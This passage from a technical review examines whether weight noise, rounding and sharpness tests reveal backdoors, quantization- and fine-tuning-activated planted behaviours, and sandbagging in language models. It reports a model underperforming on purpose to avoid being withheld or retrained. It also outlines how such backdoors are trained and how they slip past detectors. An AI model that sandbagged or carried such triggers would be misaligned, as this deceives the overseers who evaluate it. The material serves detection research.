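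Noise hardly helps against the outlier attack, as the earlier example shows. If a large weight makes the grid step 0.1 instead of 0.01, a weight of 0.03 rounds to zero, and the nearest rounding boundary is at 0.05. With σ = 0.001, that boundary is 20 standard deviations away, so noise will almost never move the weight across it. In eight tests where the outlier attack worked, noise lowered its average success rate by only about 10 points. On an 8-bit Qwen2.5-7B model prepared to comply with harmful requests, the rate rose from 71.3% to 72.7%.

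The output correction works because it restores what the component does instead of disturbing its weights at random. Its success also depends on which directions it restores. In three test cases with interval-based attacks, restoring the 32 main directions removed the planted behaviour completely. Restoring 32 random directions, chosen from those in which the outputs differed, lowered the attacks' success rates only from 76% to 64%, from 18% to 12% and from 89% to 85%.

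### Testing the quantized model itself

An examiner who suspects that a model behaves differently when quantized can quantize it and test the result. Egashira and colleagues recommend that users do this before anything else, and they want model-hosting platforms to do it too. Unlike a sharpness measurement, this test needs no separate clean model, because the released full-precision model serves as the reference.

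Quantization changes these behaviours very little in untampered models. In the untampered versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B that *ReQOR* tested, it changed the rates of advertising, refusal and harmful compliance by no more than 2 percentage points. In the attacked models, these rates usually rose by 10 points or more. Phi-2's drop in secure code from 98.0% to 18.5% would be easy to detect.

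It is hard to know what to measure. When Egashira and colleagues attacked Phi-3-mini, a model with extensive safety training, 8-bit rounding raised the share of answers mentioning McDonald's from 0.3% to 72.3% but lowered the MMLU score by only 0.9 points. A general benchmark would not have revealed the attack, although anyone who read a dozen answers would probably have noticed it. Insecure code and the refusal of one harmless request in ten are harder to spot by reading.

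Examiners also have to test every format that people will use, because a model prepared for only one format might pass in the others. In *Mind the Gap*, a single attacked Llama-3.1-8B inserted the brand name under all nine k-quant formats tested, at rates from 24% to 86%. Egashira and colleagues note that third parties commonly produce GGUF files and upload them ready-made. These uploaders could test each file once, and the results would apply to exactly the weights that users run.

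Comparing internal signals between a model's full-precision and rounded versions might remove the need to specify which behaviour to look for. *ReQOR* made this comparison on harmless prompts for three attacked models and their clean counterparts. The difference between full-precision and rounded outputs was 15–21% larger in the attacked models. It was also more concentrated, with its main direction accounting for 32–40% of the difference, compared with 16–25% in the clean models. Three pairs are too few to set a threshold, and the paper uses these figures to explain attacks, not to detect them.

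Adding noise is most useful when direct testing finds nothing but the examiner cannot rule out a behaviour that nobody thought to measure. Users can add noise to every model they download as a precaution, but they still have to test the final quantized model to check that it remains capable and that the noise has not caused new problems.

Noise can also help explain a difference that direct testing has already found. The examiner adds noise to the released weights, quantizes them again and repeats the test. If the unwanted behaviour disappears while ordinary ability survives, as in Phi-2, the behaviour probably depended on a particular arrangement of rounding errors. This would not prove that anyone arranged them deliberately, because Masud and Shefa's panda-loving model also changed when they shuffled its rounding errors, and nobody had designed it to respond to quantization. A behaviour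 that survives the noise could still be deliberate, since most of the outlier attacks would survive it too.

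## Does weight noise trigger behaviour meant to appear after fine-tuning?

In the one published experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues built language models that act normally until a user fine-tunes them, and found that Gaussian noise alone could trigger the planted behaviour in nearly every answer. Noise did not trigger the planted behaviour in the previous section's quantization-activated models when examiners tested them at full precision.

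### Models that change when users train them

Gloaguen and colleagues call their method FAB, short for "finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors". Its training loss has three terms. The regularization term keeps the released model's answers close to those of a normal model. The meta-learning term simulates a user's fine-tuning and rewards the planted behaviour in the resulting model. The noise term rewards the behaviour in copies of the model with random noise added to their weights, so that it also appears after kinds of fine-tuning the simulation did not cover.

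The planted behaviours were naming McDonald's in answers, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed each behaviour, before and after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on an ordinary public dataset.

| Model and behaviour | Released | After general instructions | After code | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
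| Llama-3.2-1B, advertising | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 27.5 | 48.3 |
| Phi-2, advertising | 0.3 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful compliance | 14.2 | 51.5 | 82.8 | 93.0 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful compliance | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
| Clean Llama-3.2-3B, harmful compliance | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, refusing harmless requests | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 25.2 | Not reported |
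| Phi-2, refusing harmless requests | 4.6 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 | Not reported |

Clean models almost never mentioned McDonald's, whatever the user trained them on, so the advertisement must come from the attacker. Harmful compliance is harder to interpret because ordinary fine-tuning also weakens a clean model's safeguards. For example, training on code raised the clean Llama-3.2-3B's rate of harmful compliance nearly tenfold.

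Fine-tuning does not always trigger the behaviour. Training on general instructions teaches a model to answer questions plainly, which counteracts advertising. The fine-tuning method also matters. When Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned the advertising Llama through LoRA adapters instead of updating all its weights, the brand appeared in only 0.2% to 8.8% of answers, depending on the dataset. An examiner who tried one short LoRA run on code would probably have missed the advertising.

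### The noise and quantization tests

Gloaguen and colleagues added noise to the advertising Llama-3.2-1B without fine-tuning it. They also rounded the model's weights to 8 and 4 bits, and repeated both tests on two versions of the attack, each missing one of the loss terms. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the brand. The norm is the length of the noise in each layer. The last row comes from a separate comparison of the three versions of the attack.

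| Change to the released weights | Full method | No noise term | No meta-learning term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Noise, norm 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Noise, norm 1 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Noise, norm 2 | 99.1 | 94.5 | 2.5 |
| Noise, norm 3 | 97.7 | 95.6 | 19.4 |
| 8-bit rounding | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4-bit rounding | 91.8 | 55.5 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning on medical questions | 40.1 | 11.9 | 0.2 |

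Noise with a norm of 2 exposed the advertisement in more than twice as many answers as fine-tuning did. It also worked on the version with no noise term, so the result does not depend on the attacker having trained with noise. Adding noise is also quicker than fine-tuning, which took about 20 minutes for this model on one dataset with a single high-end processor, because making a noisy copy only requires adding random numbers to the weights.

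The noise is small. If a layer means one of the model's 16 blocks, each with about 61 million weights, a norm of 2 corresponds to a σ of about 0.00026, roughly a quarter of the noise that removed quantization-activated behaviour from Phi-2 in the previous section. Gloaguen and colleagues recorded only the advertising rate, so the experiment does not show how much of the model's ordinary ability survived, although at norms of 2 and 3 the model could still write answers containing a brand name.

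Whether the test reveals the behaviour depends heavily on the noise level. At a norm of 1, the model trained with the full method named McDonald's in about one answer in nine, so an examiner reading 20 answers would have a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. The model trained without the noise term showed no sign of the behaviour at that level. An examiner would need to keep raising the noise until the model's ordinary abilities began to fail.

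In the version with no meta-learning term, fine-tuning never activated the advertisement, but noise with a norm of 3 brought it out in 19.4% of answers. An examiner who saw this positive result would be right to conclude that someone had planted an advertisement, but wrong to predict that users would trigger it by fine-tuning.

### A small region of normal behaviour

Gloaguen and colleagues did not map the region around the released weights, so any account of it is inference. Random noise has almost no component along any one direction chosen in advance (see the section on noise), so it cannot be retracing the path that fine-tuning takes. More likely, moving the weights in most directions produces a model that advertises, once the distance in each layer exceeds a threshold between 1 and 2. The released model would then sit in a small region of normal behaviour surrounded by models that advertise.

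Luck is an unlikely explanation. Both versions trained with the meta-learning term advertised heavily at norms of 2 and 3, giving four positive results. If only one direction in ten led to the behaviour, the chance of four independent draws all producing it would be 1 in 10,000.

The quantization results are consistent with the noise results. If Llama-3.2-1B's rounding intervals are about as wide as those of Qwen2.5-3B in the previous section, rounding errors have a norm of about 1.6 per layer at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. The 8-bit norm is in the range where the advertisement was just beginning to appear under noise, and the 4-bit norm is far above it. This estimate is rough, and rounding errors are not random, but their size alone could explain why only 4-bit rounding exposed the model.

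The region may be so small because the model learned to advertise in general, and then learned a delicate correction that hides this behaviour at exactly the released weights. One of Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation, because the planted behaviour was the default and regularization hid it. When they weakened the regularization term in a Phi-2 model meant to refuse harmless requests after fine-tuning, the model refused 95.8% of them before any fine-tuning.

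The attacker also faces a different problem from someone who plants quantization-activated behaviour. Rounding changes the released weights to values the attacker can predict, so the hidden behaviour needs to exist only at those values, and random noise will usually miss it. Fine-tuning on an unknown dataset could change the weights in many different ways. An attacker who wants the behaviour to appear in every case has to make it exist across a wide range of weights, so noise is more likely to trigger it. A later section discusses whether an attacker could avoid this.

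These results do not establish that the loss surface is sharp, because Gloaguen and colleagues report no Hessian or other curvature measurement. A model could start mentioning a restaurant while its loss on ordinary text barely changed, and a sharpness test on that text would then show little.

### How far the result reaches

The noise test covers one behaviour in one model with about a billion weights. Gloaguen and colleagues did not publish noise results for harmful compliance, refusals or Phi-2. The attack has worked on models with up to 3 billion weights, and they did not have the computing power to try larger ones.

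They also knew what to count. As with quantization, an examiner who did not know could easily miss a behaviour less conspicuous than advertising.

Making a behaviour depend on a keyword can hide it, even if it is obvious when it appears. In another experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B to advertise a brand only after fine-tuning and only when the prompt contained "sudo", a common computer command. After fine-tuning, the brand appeared in 40% to 68% of answers to prompts with the keyword and in at most 0.4% of the others. They did not test noise on this model. Even if noise fully activated the behaviour, an examiner whose prompts never included the keyword would see normal answers. Questions about Linux might include "sudo" by accident, but an attacker could easily choose a rarer word.

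Different weight changes may call for different tests, because no single change, including rounding, is a dependable substitute for all the others. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) prepared copies of Llama-3.1-8B to each advertise a brand after one kind of change. The copy prepared for merging, which combines a model's weights with those of another model, named the brand in every answer after merging and in none after 4-bit rounding or pruning. The copy prepared for quantization named it in 83% of answers after 4-bit rounding and in none after merging or pruning.

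In the same study, Zhan and colleagues also built a larger model, with 8 billion weights, to change its behaviour under quantization, pruning or merging. They did not prepare it for fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text made it advertise in 71% of answers within 100 steps. Fine-tuning on code did not activate the behaviour. This resembles the wide spread of behaviour inferred for FAB, but Zhan and colleagues report no test in which noise alone was the trigger.

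### False alarms

Gloaguen and colleagues did not run the noise test on clean models. This omission hardly matters for the advertisement, because a clean model is unlikely to start naming McDonald's when its weights shift slightly. It matters much more for safety behaviour, which random weight changes can damage in any model.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes ordinary safety-trained models as sitting in a "safety basin", a region of weights within which they remain safe. Safety collapses abruptly at the edge of the basin, so a sudden loss of refusals under noise is not in itself a sign of tampering. A more informative test is to compare the distance from the released weights to the edge with the same distance for a reference model. The paper estimates the size of the basin by averaging the safety margin over 100 random directions, and an examiner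 could run the same measurement on both models.

Some clean models lose safety gradually as well. In *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), doubling the weight noise on a safety-trained model raised one attack success rate from 10% to 25% and another from 15% to 28%, while a third stayed near 12%. An examiner who treated any rise in harmful answers as evidence of planted behaviour would have flagged that model.

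Chen and colleagues found that, in some cases, a model's safe behaviour is as resilient to noise as its basic language ability. Such models allow a better rule. A suspect model from the same family would stand out if noise made it stop refusing harmful requests but left it fluent.

Rounding has the same problem. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that quantization made an ordinary Qwen3-4B less likely to refuse unsafe requests and more likely to give deceptive answers. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single run on 300 test questions, judged by another language model. It also conflicts with *ReQOR*, where rounding barely changed the behaviour of the two clean models. Rounding probably affects safety differently in different models, which is another reason to test a clean relative alongside the suspect model.

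### A backdoor that fine-tuning completes

Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor in models that work with images. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and that developers often adapt to classify images. The trigger is an almost invisible pattern in the picture. Before fine-tuning, the model assigned pictures with the pattern to the attacker's chosen class less than 1% of the time. Afterwards it did so more than 99% of the time on all five datasets tested, including flowers, food and pets.

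Like FAB, the attack simulates the user's fine-tuning and trains the model for how it will behave afterwards. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's data. When Li and colleagues left out the simulation, the trigger already worked on 85% of pictures before fine-tuning. With the full method, the backdoor worked at least 94% of the time after fine-tuning, with every optimizer, learning rate and fine-tuning method they tried, which makes it more dependable than FAB's advertisement.

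The released model passed all seven backdoor detectors in the study. Li and colleagues explain that these detectors look for the effects of an already active backdoor, and the one in the released model is still inactive. They report no tests with weight noise and no curvature measurements.

The FAB results give some reason to think noise might activate this backdoor, since the version trained only with simulated fine-tuning and regularization responded strongly to noise. But as with any backdoor, the examiner would still need the pattern to see the effect. A more promising test would be to add noise, or fine-tune the model on clean pictures, and then run the existing detectors on the altered copy. If the change activated the backdoor, there would at least be something for the detectors to find. Li and colleagues did not publish such a test.

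### Models that fail on purpose

Developers can also protect a model by training it to break when someone changes its weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmful examples, and several research groups have tried to build models that stop working when someone does this.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7B to lose its general ability under harmful fine-tuning. Their method, SEAM, works on two gradients: $g_h$, from harmful training data, and $g_o$, from ordinary data. A small training step of size $\eta$ on harmful data moves the weights by $-\eta g_h$, which changes the loss on ordinary data by approximately

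$$\Delta L_o \approx -\eta\, g_h^\top g_o.$$

SEAM trains the two gradients to point in opposite directions. The product $g_h^\top g_o$ is then negative, so every step towards harmful behaviour raises the ordinary loss.

As released, the protected model averaged 50.8% on four general benchmarks, against 51.6% for the original, and learned harmless tasks about as well. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on kinds of harmful material that SEAM's training had not covered. At the highest learning rate, the unprotected model scored 77.5% for harmfulness and averaged 48.9% on the benchmarks. The protected model scored zero for harmfulness, but its benchmark average fell to 26.6%, close to what guessing would score on some tasks.

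*CTRAP* (2025) aims for a similar collapse, in which a model answers with nonsense after persistent harmful fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues describe its method as simulating one step of harmful fine-tuning and training the model to fail after that step. FAB's meta-learning term uses the same principle, but trains the model to produce an advertisement instead of nonsense.

Some protections also respond to harmless training. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) proposes models that work normally when released but gain much less than usual from any unauthorized fine-tuning. Trusted users get better results because the developer gives them a secret list of which weights to update. An examiner who fine-tuned such a model on medical questions might mistake its poor progress for a sign of sabotage.

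*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes a kind of protective training that doesn't make the model fragile. The training is meant to make safeguards survive tampering while still letting users fine-tune the model on unrelated subjects such as economics.

Among the protective models that do collapse, SEAM's might not trip a noise test. The change in ordinary loss described above depends on moving in a particular direction, and that term averages to zero under random noise. SEAM also doesn't require unusual curvature, only that harmful training should raise the ordinary loss. FAB responded strongly to noise, so a model trained like *CTRAP*'s could be more sensitive than SEAM's, but this is a guess based on the similarity between FAB's and *CTRAP*'s training.

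These protections are not yet reliable. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for removing hazardous knowledge. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that such brittleness hurts a defender more than an attacker. A protection has to withstand every attempt to remove it, whereas a planted behaviour does damage even if only some users activate it.

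The kind of behaviour that appears after the weights change is therefore better evidence of intent than the fact that behaviour changed. An advertisement in every answer is hard to explain as a safeguard, but a collapse into nonsense could be protection, sabotage or fragility. A developer who uses such a collapse to protect a model can say so in its documentation, although an attacker could make the same claim.

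## Does weight noise uncover abilities that a model is holding back?

Weight noise often raises the scores of language models prompted to do badly. It helps much less with models trained to do badly, and it can also raise the scores of models that are hiding nothing. Most of the evidence for the method comes from Tice and colleagues, and the main evidence against relying on it comes from an exercise led by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

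### Three ways to make a model underperform

Tice and colleagues produced sandbagging in three ways, most often with a prompt. They told Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to get about three-quarters of their answers wrong, and three Phi-3 models to get the vast majority wrong. For comparison, they also prompted the same models to answer accurately.

They also used two password-locked models, one that hides its ability at mathematics and one that hides hazardous knowledge. They compared each with the same model when given the password.

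In the third method, the researchers did not tell the model to underperform. They gave Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, a prompt asking for its best work on grade-school mathematics problems. Before each problem, the model also saw a developer's note warning that if it scored above 5%, the developers would withhold it and erase its knowledge of arithmetic. With this note, the model solved 66.6% of 30 problems, and in one answer it wrote that solving the problem correctly might jeopardize its deployment. In the control condition, the note attached consequences to scoring below 95% instead. When the researchers deleted a remark about monitoring from the prompt, the model went back to full performance.

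For each model, Tice and colleagues ran the noise sweep described earlier, with five seeds and about 500 noisy copies. They then calculated an improvement ratio:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{best score of any noisy copy}}{\text{score without noise}}.$$

A ratio of 1.5 means that the best noisy copy scored one and a half times as high as the unaltered model. The table gives the range of average ratios across the benchmarks used for each model. The benchmarks were three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, the AI2 science questions and WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge), the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, and the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

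| Model and method | Benchmarks | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 5 | 1.03–1.14 | 1.18–1.97 |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 4 | 1.00–1.07 | 1.52–2.48 |
| Phi-3-mini, prompted | 3 | 1.00–1.05 | 1.27–1.76 |
| Phi-3-small, prompted | 3 | 1.02–1.05 | 1.20–1.54 |
| Phi-3-medium, prompted | 3 | 1.03–1.05 | 2.25–10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 3 | 1.00–1.05 | 1.56–2.74 |
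| DeepSeek-7B, password-locked | GSM8K | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B, password-locked | WMDP | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, developer's note | GSM8K | 1.08 | 1.52 |

In all 24 comparisons, the ratio was higher when the model was sandbagging. The highest average for a normally performing model was 1.14 and the lowest for a sandbagging one was 1.18, so a single threshold could narrowly separate the two groups of averages in the table.

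Two noisy copies of Mistral Large solved all 30 problems, and their written reasoning did not mention the developer's note. If each answer had an independent two-thirds chance of being right, a perfect score would occur about once in 190,000 attempts, so luck is an implausible explanation even with hundreds of copies. But this is one run on 30 problems, which Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat.

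Tice and colleagues also trained a small decision-tree classifier to label a model as sandbagging or normal from its improvement ratio alone. They tested it on one model at a time, after training it on the others, and its average accuracy was 96.2%. A simpler linear classifier scored 86.7%. The 96.2% average counts each model equally, although Llama-3.1-70B has six results and Llama-3-8B has 50. If every result counts equally, the accuracy is about 95%. The decision tree's accuracy was lowest, at 90%, for Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-small. Tice and colleagues think the errors on Llama-3-8B were probably false alarms on GSM8K, where normal performance produced the ratio of 1.14.

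### Problems with the improvement ratio

Because no score can exceed 100%, the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the score without noise. A model that starts at 90% can reach a ratio of at most 1.11, while one that starts at 25% can reach 4. Normally performing models start higher, so they would tend to have lower ratios even if noise helped both groups equally.

For example, Mistral Large's ratio of 1.515 corresponds to a rise from 66% to 100%, and the control's ratio of 1.075 would result from a rise from 93% to 100%. If so, noise brought both conditions to a perfect score, and the ratios differ only because the starting scores differed.

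Comparing odds would reduce this problem. Rises from 90% to 95% and from 20% to 25% are both five points, but the improvement ratio is 1.06 for the first and 1.25 for the second. The odds of a correct answer increase by a factor of 2.1 in the first case, from 9 to 19, and by a factor of only 1.3 in the second. Taylor and colleagues used odds for this reason when they measured the effect of different prompts, but they kept the improvement ratio for their noise tests.

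A model that picks wrong answers on purpose can score below chance, so noise may raise its score just by scrambling its answers. This affects the most striking number in the table, Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 on the AI2 science questions. That ratio means the model's starting score was below 10%, while guessing among four options gives about 25%. Scrambling alone could therefore have produced a ratio of at least 2.6. Reaching 10.29 that way would have taken extraordinary luck, since even from a starting score of 4% it would require a final score of 41%.

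Luck can raise the ratio because the ratio uses the best of about 500 scores. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions and every noisy copy guesses independently. The copies' scores would average 25% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and the best of 500 would be about 38%. A model that started at 25% would then have a ratio of 1.5 without any hidden ability. Tice and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to aim for roughly that starting score, and the models' ratios on MMLU were 1.45 and 1.52. Luck would probably contribute less in practice, since many copies get too little noise to start guessing, and badly damaged models often repeat one letter. But the same luck wouldn't raise the ratio of a normally performing model, because 38% is well below its starting score.

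### Which controls answer these problems?

GSM8K is the best check on scrambling because its problems aren't multiple choice, and a broken model almost never guesses the right number. Noise still raised sandbagging models' scores on it, by average ratios of 1.80 for Llama-3-8B and 1.86 for Mistral-7B. These averages are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.28 and 0.57. The password-locked DeepSeek's ratio was 5.0 with a standard error of 1.7, possibly because the locked model solved so few problems that one or two more changed the ratio greatly.

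In another control, Tice and colleagues varied the amount of sandbagging by telling Llama-3-8B to get at most a certain percentage of the science questions right. They tried ten limits and changed only that number in the prompt, so prompt length could not explain the results. The model adjusted its score to the limit, up to a maximum of about 75%. For every limit below 70%, noise improved the score by more than 10%. Some of those limits are well above 25%, where scrambling would lower the score.

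When given the password, neither password-locked model improved by more than about 1% on average under weight noise. This is probably not because their scores were already near the maximum, since models with only 7 billion weights were probably far from a perfect score on these tests.

Tice and colleagues measured the effect of extra seeds by drawing 100 new ones at the best noise level for three sandbagging models. The best score kept rising as they added seeds, with gains slowing only near the model's normal performance. Guessing is very unlikely to raise a score that far. But they chose and scored the best noised copies on the same questions, so the recovered scores are still somewhat too high. Testing those copies on new questions, as Gan and Isola do, would fix this.

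Together, the controls are good evidence that noise can undo prompted sandbagging. They are weaker evidence for the size of any particular ratio, and they include only two models trained to sandbag.

### An independent replication

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a project from an AI safety training course, repeated the prompted experiment with a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. It tested the model on 350 GSM8K problems, with ten seeds and five noise levels. Noise brought the sandbagging model up to its true ability for only some of the seeds.

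The project also found that the model usually underperformed by skipping its step-by-step reasoning and giving a number straight away. Among the noisy copies given the sandbagging prompt, accuracy closely followed how often the model reasoned before answering. With the normal prompt, the model rarely skipped its reasoning at any noise level.

In this case, noise seems to have worked by making the model less likely to follow one part of its prompt. That is fairly easy to do, since the noise didn't have to repair any skill or remove anything from the weights. Small changes in the prompt's wording also determined whether the model sandbagged at all, so the behaviour was already fragile.

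For some seeds, a small amount of noise lowered the sandbagging model's score, while a larger amount of the same noise raised it. An examiner who tried only one low noise level could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

### A blinded test with trained sandbaggers

Taylor and colleagues ran an auditing game to test whether examiners could identify sandbagging models without knowing how they were made. A red team prepared two password-locked sandbaggers, both made from Llama-3.3-70B, and three decoys. A blue team of three or four people then estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. They could compare the five models with Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model they knew to be benign.

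The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal signals. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models.

| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's estimate before training | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitates Llama-3.1-8B on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
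| Oak | Sandbagger that underperforms on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Decoy that overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Decoy that sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Copy of Llama-3.1-8B padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Their first report called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". They suspected Yew because it performed poorly for its apparent size, although it was a copy of the model they trusted. The team's probability estimates may overstate their confidence, because a sandbagger counted as caught only if they put the probability that it was sandbagging at 90% or higher.

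Training was the most useful method. The blue team fine-tuned a suspect on a single correct solution to a test question and checked whether its score on the whole test rose. They did this with every suspect except Yew, which they had no time to train. This exposed Cedar and would also have exposed Oak, whose score on the hacking challenges later rose by 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it. The same training raised Baobab's score on a hard science test by 10 points, which kept the blue team wrongly suspicious of it.

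The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that removing sandbagging by training a model on perfect solutions is more reliable than detecting it. It adds that outside testers often lack permission to train a model, and that perfect solutions are hard to write for open-ended tasks. A noise test would be most attractive in those cases, since it needs neither training nor solutions.

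### The noise tests after the game

The blue team did not use noise. Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They tested the two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, on eight tasks, with and without their passwords. They did not test the three decoys, so the results below for normal performance also come from Cedar and Oak.

They first confirmed that their version of the method worked on prompted models, where the improvement ratio was typically about 2. On the trained models the ratio was much lower, averaging 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it was not. The difference is probably real (p = 0.018), but the two groups overlap heavily, with standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076.

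The ceiling explains only part of the weaker result. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, Cedar scored 75% without its password and 90% with it, so restoring its full ability required a ratio of only 1.2. Some noisy copies reached 1.25 on that test and on the hard science test. But on the hacking challenges, the password raised Cedar's score from 31% to 58%, a ratio of 1.9, and typical ratios for noisy copies fell far short of that.

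Training may have made Cedar's sandbagging harder to disrupt. A model prompted to sandbag has to follow an unusual instruction on every question, and noise can interfere with that. The red team instead trained Cedar to reproduce the probabilities that a weaker model assigns to every possible next word, so its weak answers do not depend on an instruction or on any reasoning about the test. Few small weight changes may stop this imitation without also damaging the ability it hides.

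The tests also needed a surprising amount of computing power, according to Taylor and Bloom's informal commentary on the game. Running 500 noisy copies on each of the game's 78 hacking challenges would take 39,000 attempts, each with many steps. Tice and colleagues' experiment with Mistral Large took 24 hours on eight high-end processors, even though its mathematics problems were short.

### Hidden ability without sandbagging

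A model can score below its ability without anyone intending it to. It may misunderstand the answer format, respond badly to a particular prompt, or have lost some skill during later training. Researchers call this under-elicitation, and Taylor and colleagues suspect that it is what noise tests detect.

The improvement ratio had a correlation of 0.74 with how far the model's score had fallen below that of the original Llama-3.3-70B, and the trend was much the same with and without the password. For example, Oak scored 80% on BIG-Bench Hard whether or not it had its password, against 88% for the original model. The red team had not meant Oak to sandbag on this benchmark, so the loss was a side effect of training, but noise still raised its score considerably.

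Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model that has lost more ability starts from a lower score, which makes the ratio larger for the same gain in points. The Oak example does not depend on this effect, because it is a real gain on a task where nobody had deliberately introduced sandbagging.

Taylor and Bloom go further and argue that password-locking has the same structure as under-elicitation, because in both cases the model does better under some condition the examiner has not tried. If they are right, measuring improvement alone could not separate the two, and the examiner would need evidence about how the underperformance arose.

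Random weight changes can also improve ordinary language models, as described in the section on noise. Gan and Isola considered and rejected the idea that hidden sandbagging could explain their gains. Their method substantially improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and methods are public, so anyone can check that its developers did not train it to underperform.

Much of the improvement was in answer format. Gan and Isola raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM8K to 86.7%. Of the gain, 19.0 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in a format the checker rejected, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. A noise test that counted both kinds would overstate the model's hidden ability.

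These gains can't be compared directly with an improvement ratio, because each answer was chosen by a vote among 50 selected copies. Dufour and colleagues cite the largest gain, from 10.8% to 63.6% for Llama-3.1-8B on a number puzzle. That would be a ratio of 5.9, higher than all but one of Tice and colleagues' sandbagging results, but voting can raise accuracy without noise. On the same kind of puzzle, Dufour and colleagues matched the gain from noisy copies by voting among ordinary random samples from the unaltered OLMo-3-7B, which raised its accuracy from 66.6% to 92.1%.

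Work on evolution strategies provides a cleaner comparison. This training method scores many noisy copies of a model and moves the weights towards the better ones. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied it to models with billions of weights. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on small Sudoku puzzles and on the number puzzle. At different stages of training, they scored 300 noisy copies individually, without voting, at each of several noise levels.

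Before training, noise left the average score roughly unchanged but spread the scores out, so many noisy copies beat the original. After 100 rounds of training, noise consistently lowered the average. After 500 rounds on Sudoku, noise with σ = 0.001 left the scores several standard deviations below the unaltered model's. Learning the task was therefore enough to take the model from having many better neighbours to having almost none.

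Tice and colleagues assume that noise rarely helps a model that is already performing as well as it can. The results of Dailey and colleagues support this assumption for models trained on the task being tested. But ordinary released models have usually not had that training, so they may improve under noise even if nobody has hidden an ability in them.

An examiner who wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous may not need to know why its original score was low. If a noisy copy solves far more problems, including new ones, the original score understated what is possible with these weights. The cause matters much more if the examiner is deciding whether to accuse a developer of deception or to distrust the model's behaviour elsewhere.

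### What share of flagged models would be sandbagging?

If sandbagging is rare, even an accurate test will mostly flag models that aren't sandbagging. Half of the results that Tice and colleagues used to test their classifier came from sandbagging models. The share would probably be far lower among released models.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are sandbagging, and that the classifier is right 96.2% of the time for both sandbagging and non-sandbagging models. It would flag about 48 of the 50 sandbaggers and 36 of the 950 others, so about 57% of the flagged models would be sandbagging.

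Now suppose the improvement ratios look like those in the auditing game, and the examiner flags any ratio above 1.16, a threshold that separates all of Tice and colleagues' averages for sandbagging models from those for other models. If both groups of ratios follow bell curves with the averages and standard deviations given above, the test flags 14 of the 50 sandbaggers and misses 36. It also flags 51 of the other models, so only 22% of the flagged models are sandbagging.

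| Share of models that sandbag | Flagged models that are sandbagging, with 96.2% accuracy | Flagged models that are sandbagging, with the auditing game's ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 96% | 84% |
| 1 in 20 | 57% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 5% |

These percentages are only illustrations, because nobody knows the true share and the auditing game involved too few models to give dependable error rates. Testing on more benchmarks would make false alarms more common. With the auditing game's ratios, a normal model has about a 5% chance of exceeding 1.16 on one benchmark. It has a 24% chance of doing so at least once over five benchmarks, if the results are independent.

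An examiner could retest the best noisy copies on new questions to remove the false alarms caused by luck. Under-elicited models would still be flagged, because their improvement is real. Fine-tuning a flagged model on a correct solution would not reliably show whether it was sandbagging either, since in the auditing game this raised the scores of sandbaggers and of some decoys.

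## Do backdoors with an input trigger show up in sharpness or noise tests?

A backdoor that responds to a trigger in the input already works in the released weights, so there is no reason to expect the loss to rise steeply near those weights or the network's behaviour to change when they are perturbed. Whether a sharpness measurement reveals the backdoor depends largely on the data used to compute the loss. On triggered inputs, backdoored networks range from very flat to very sharp. On ordinary inputs, most of them look normal on the standard measures, although two newer methods find differences.

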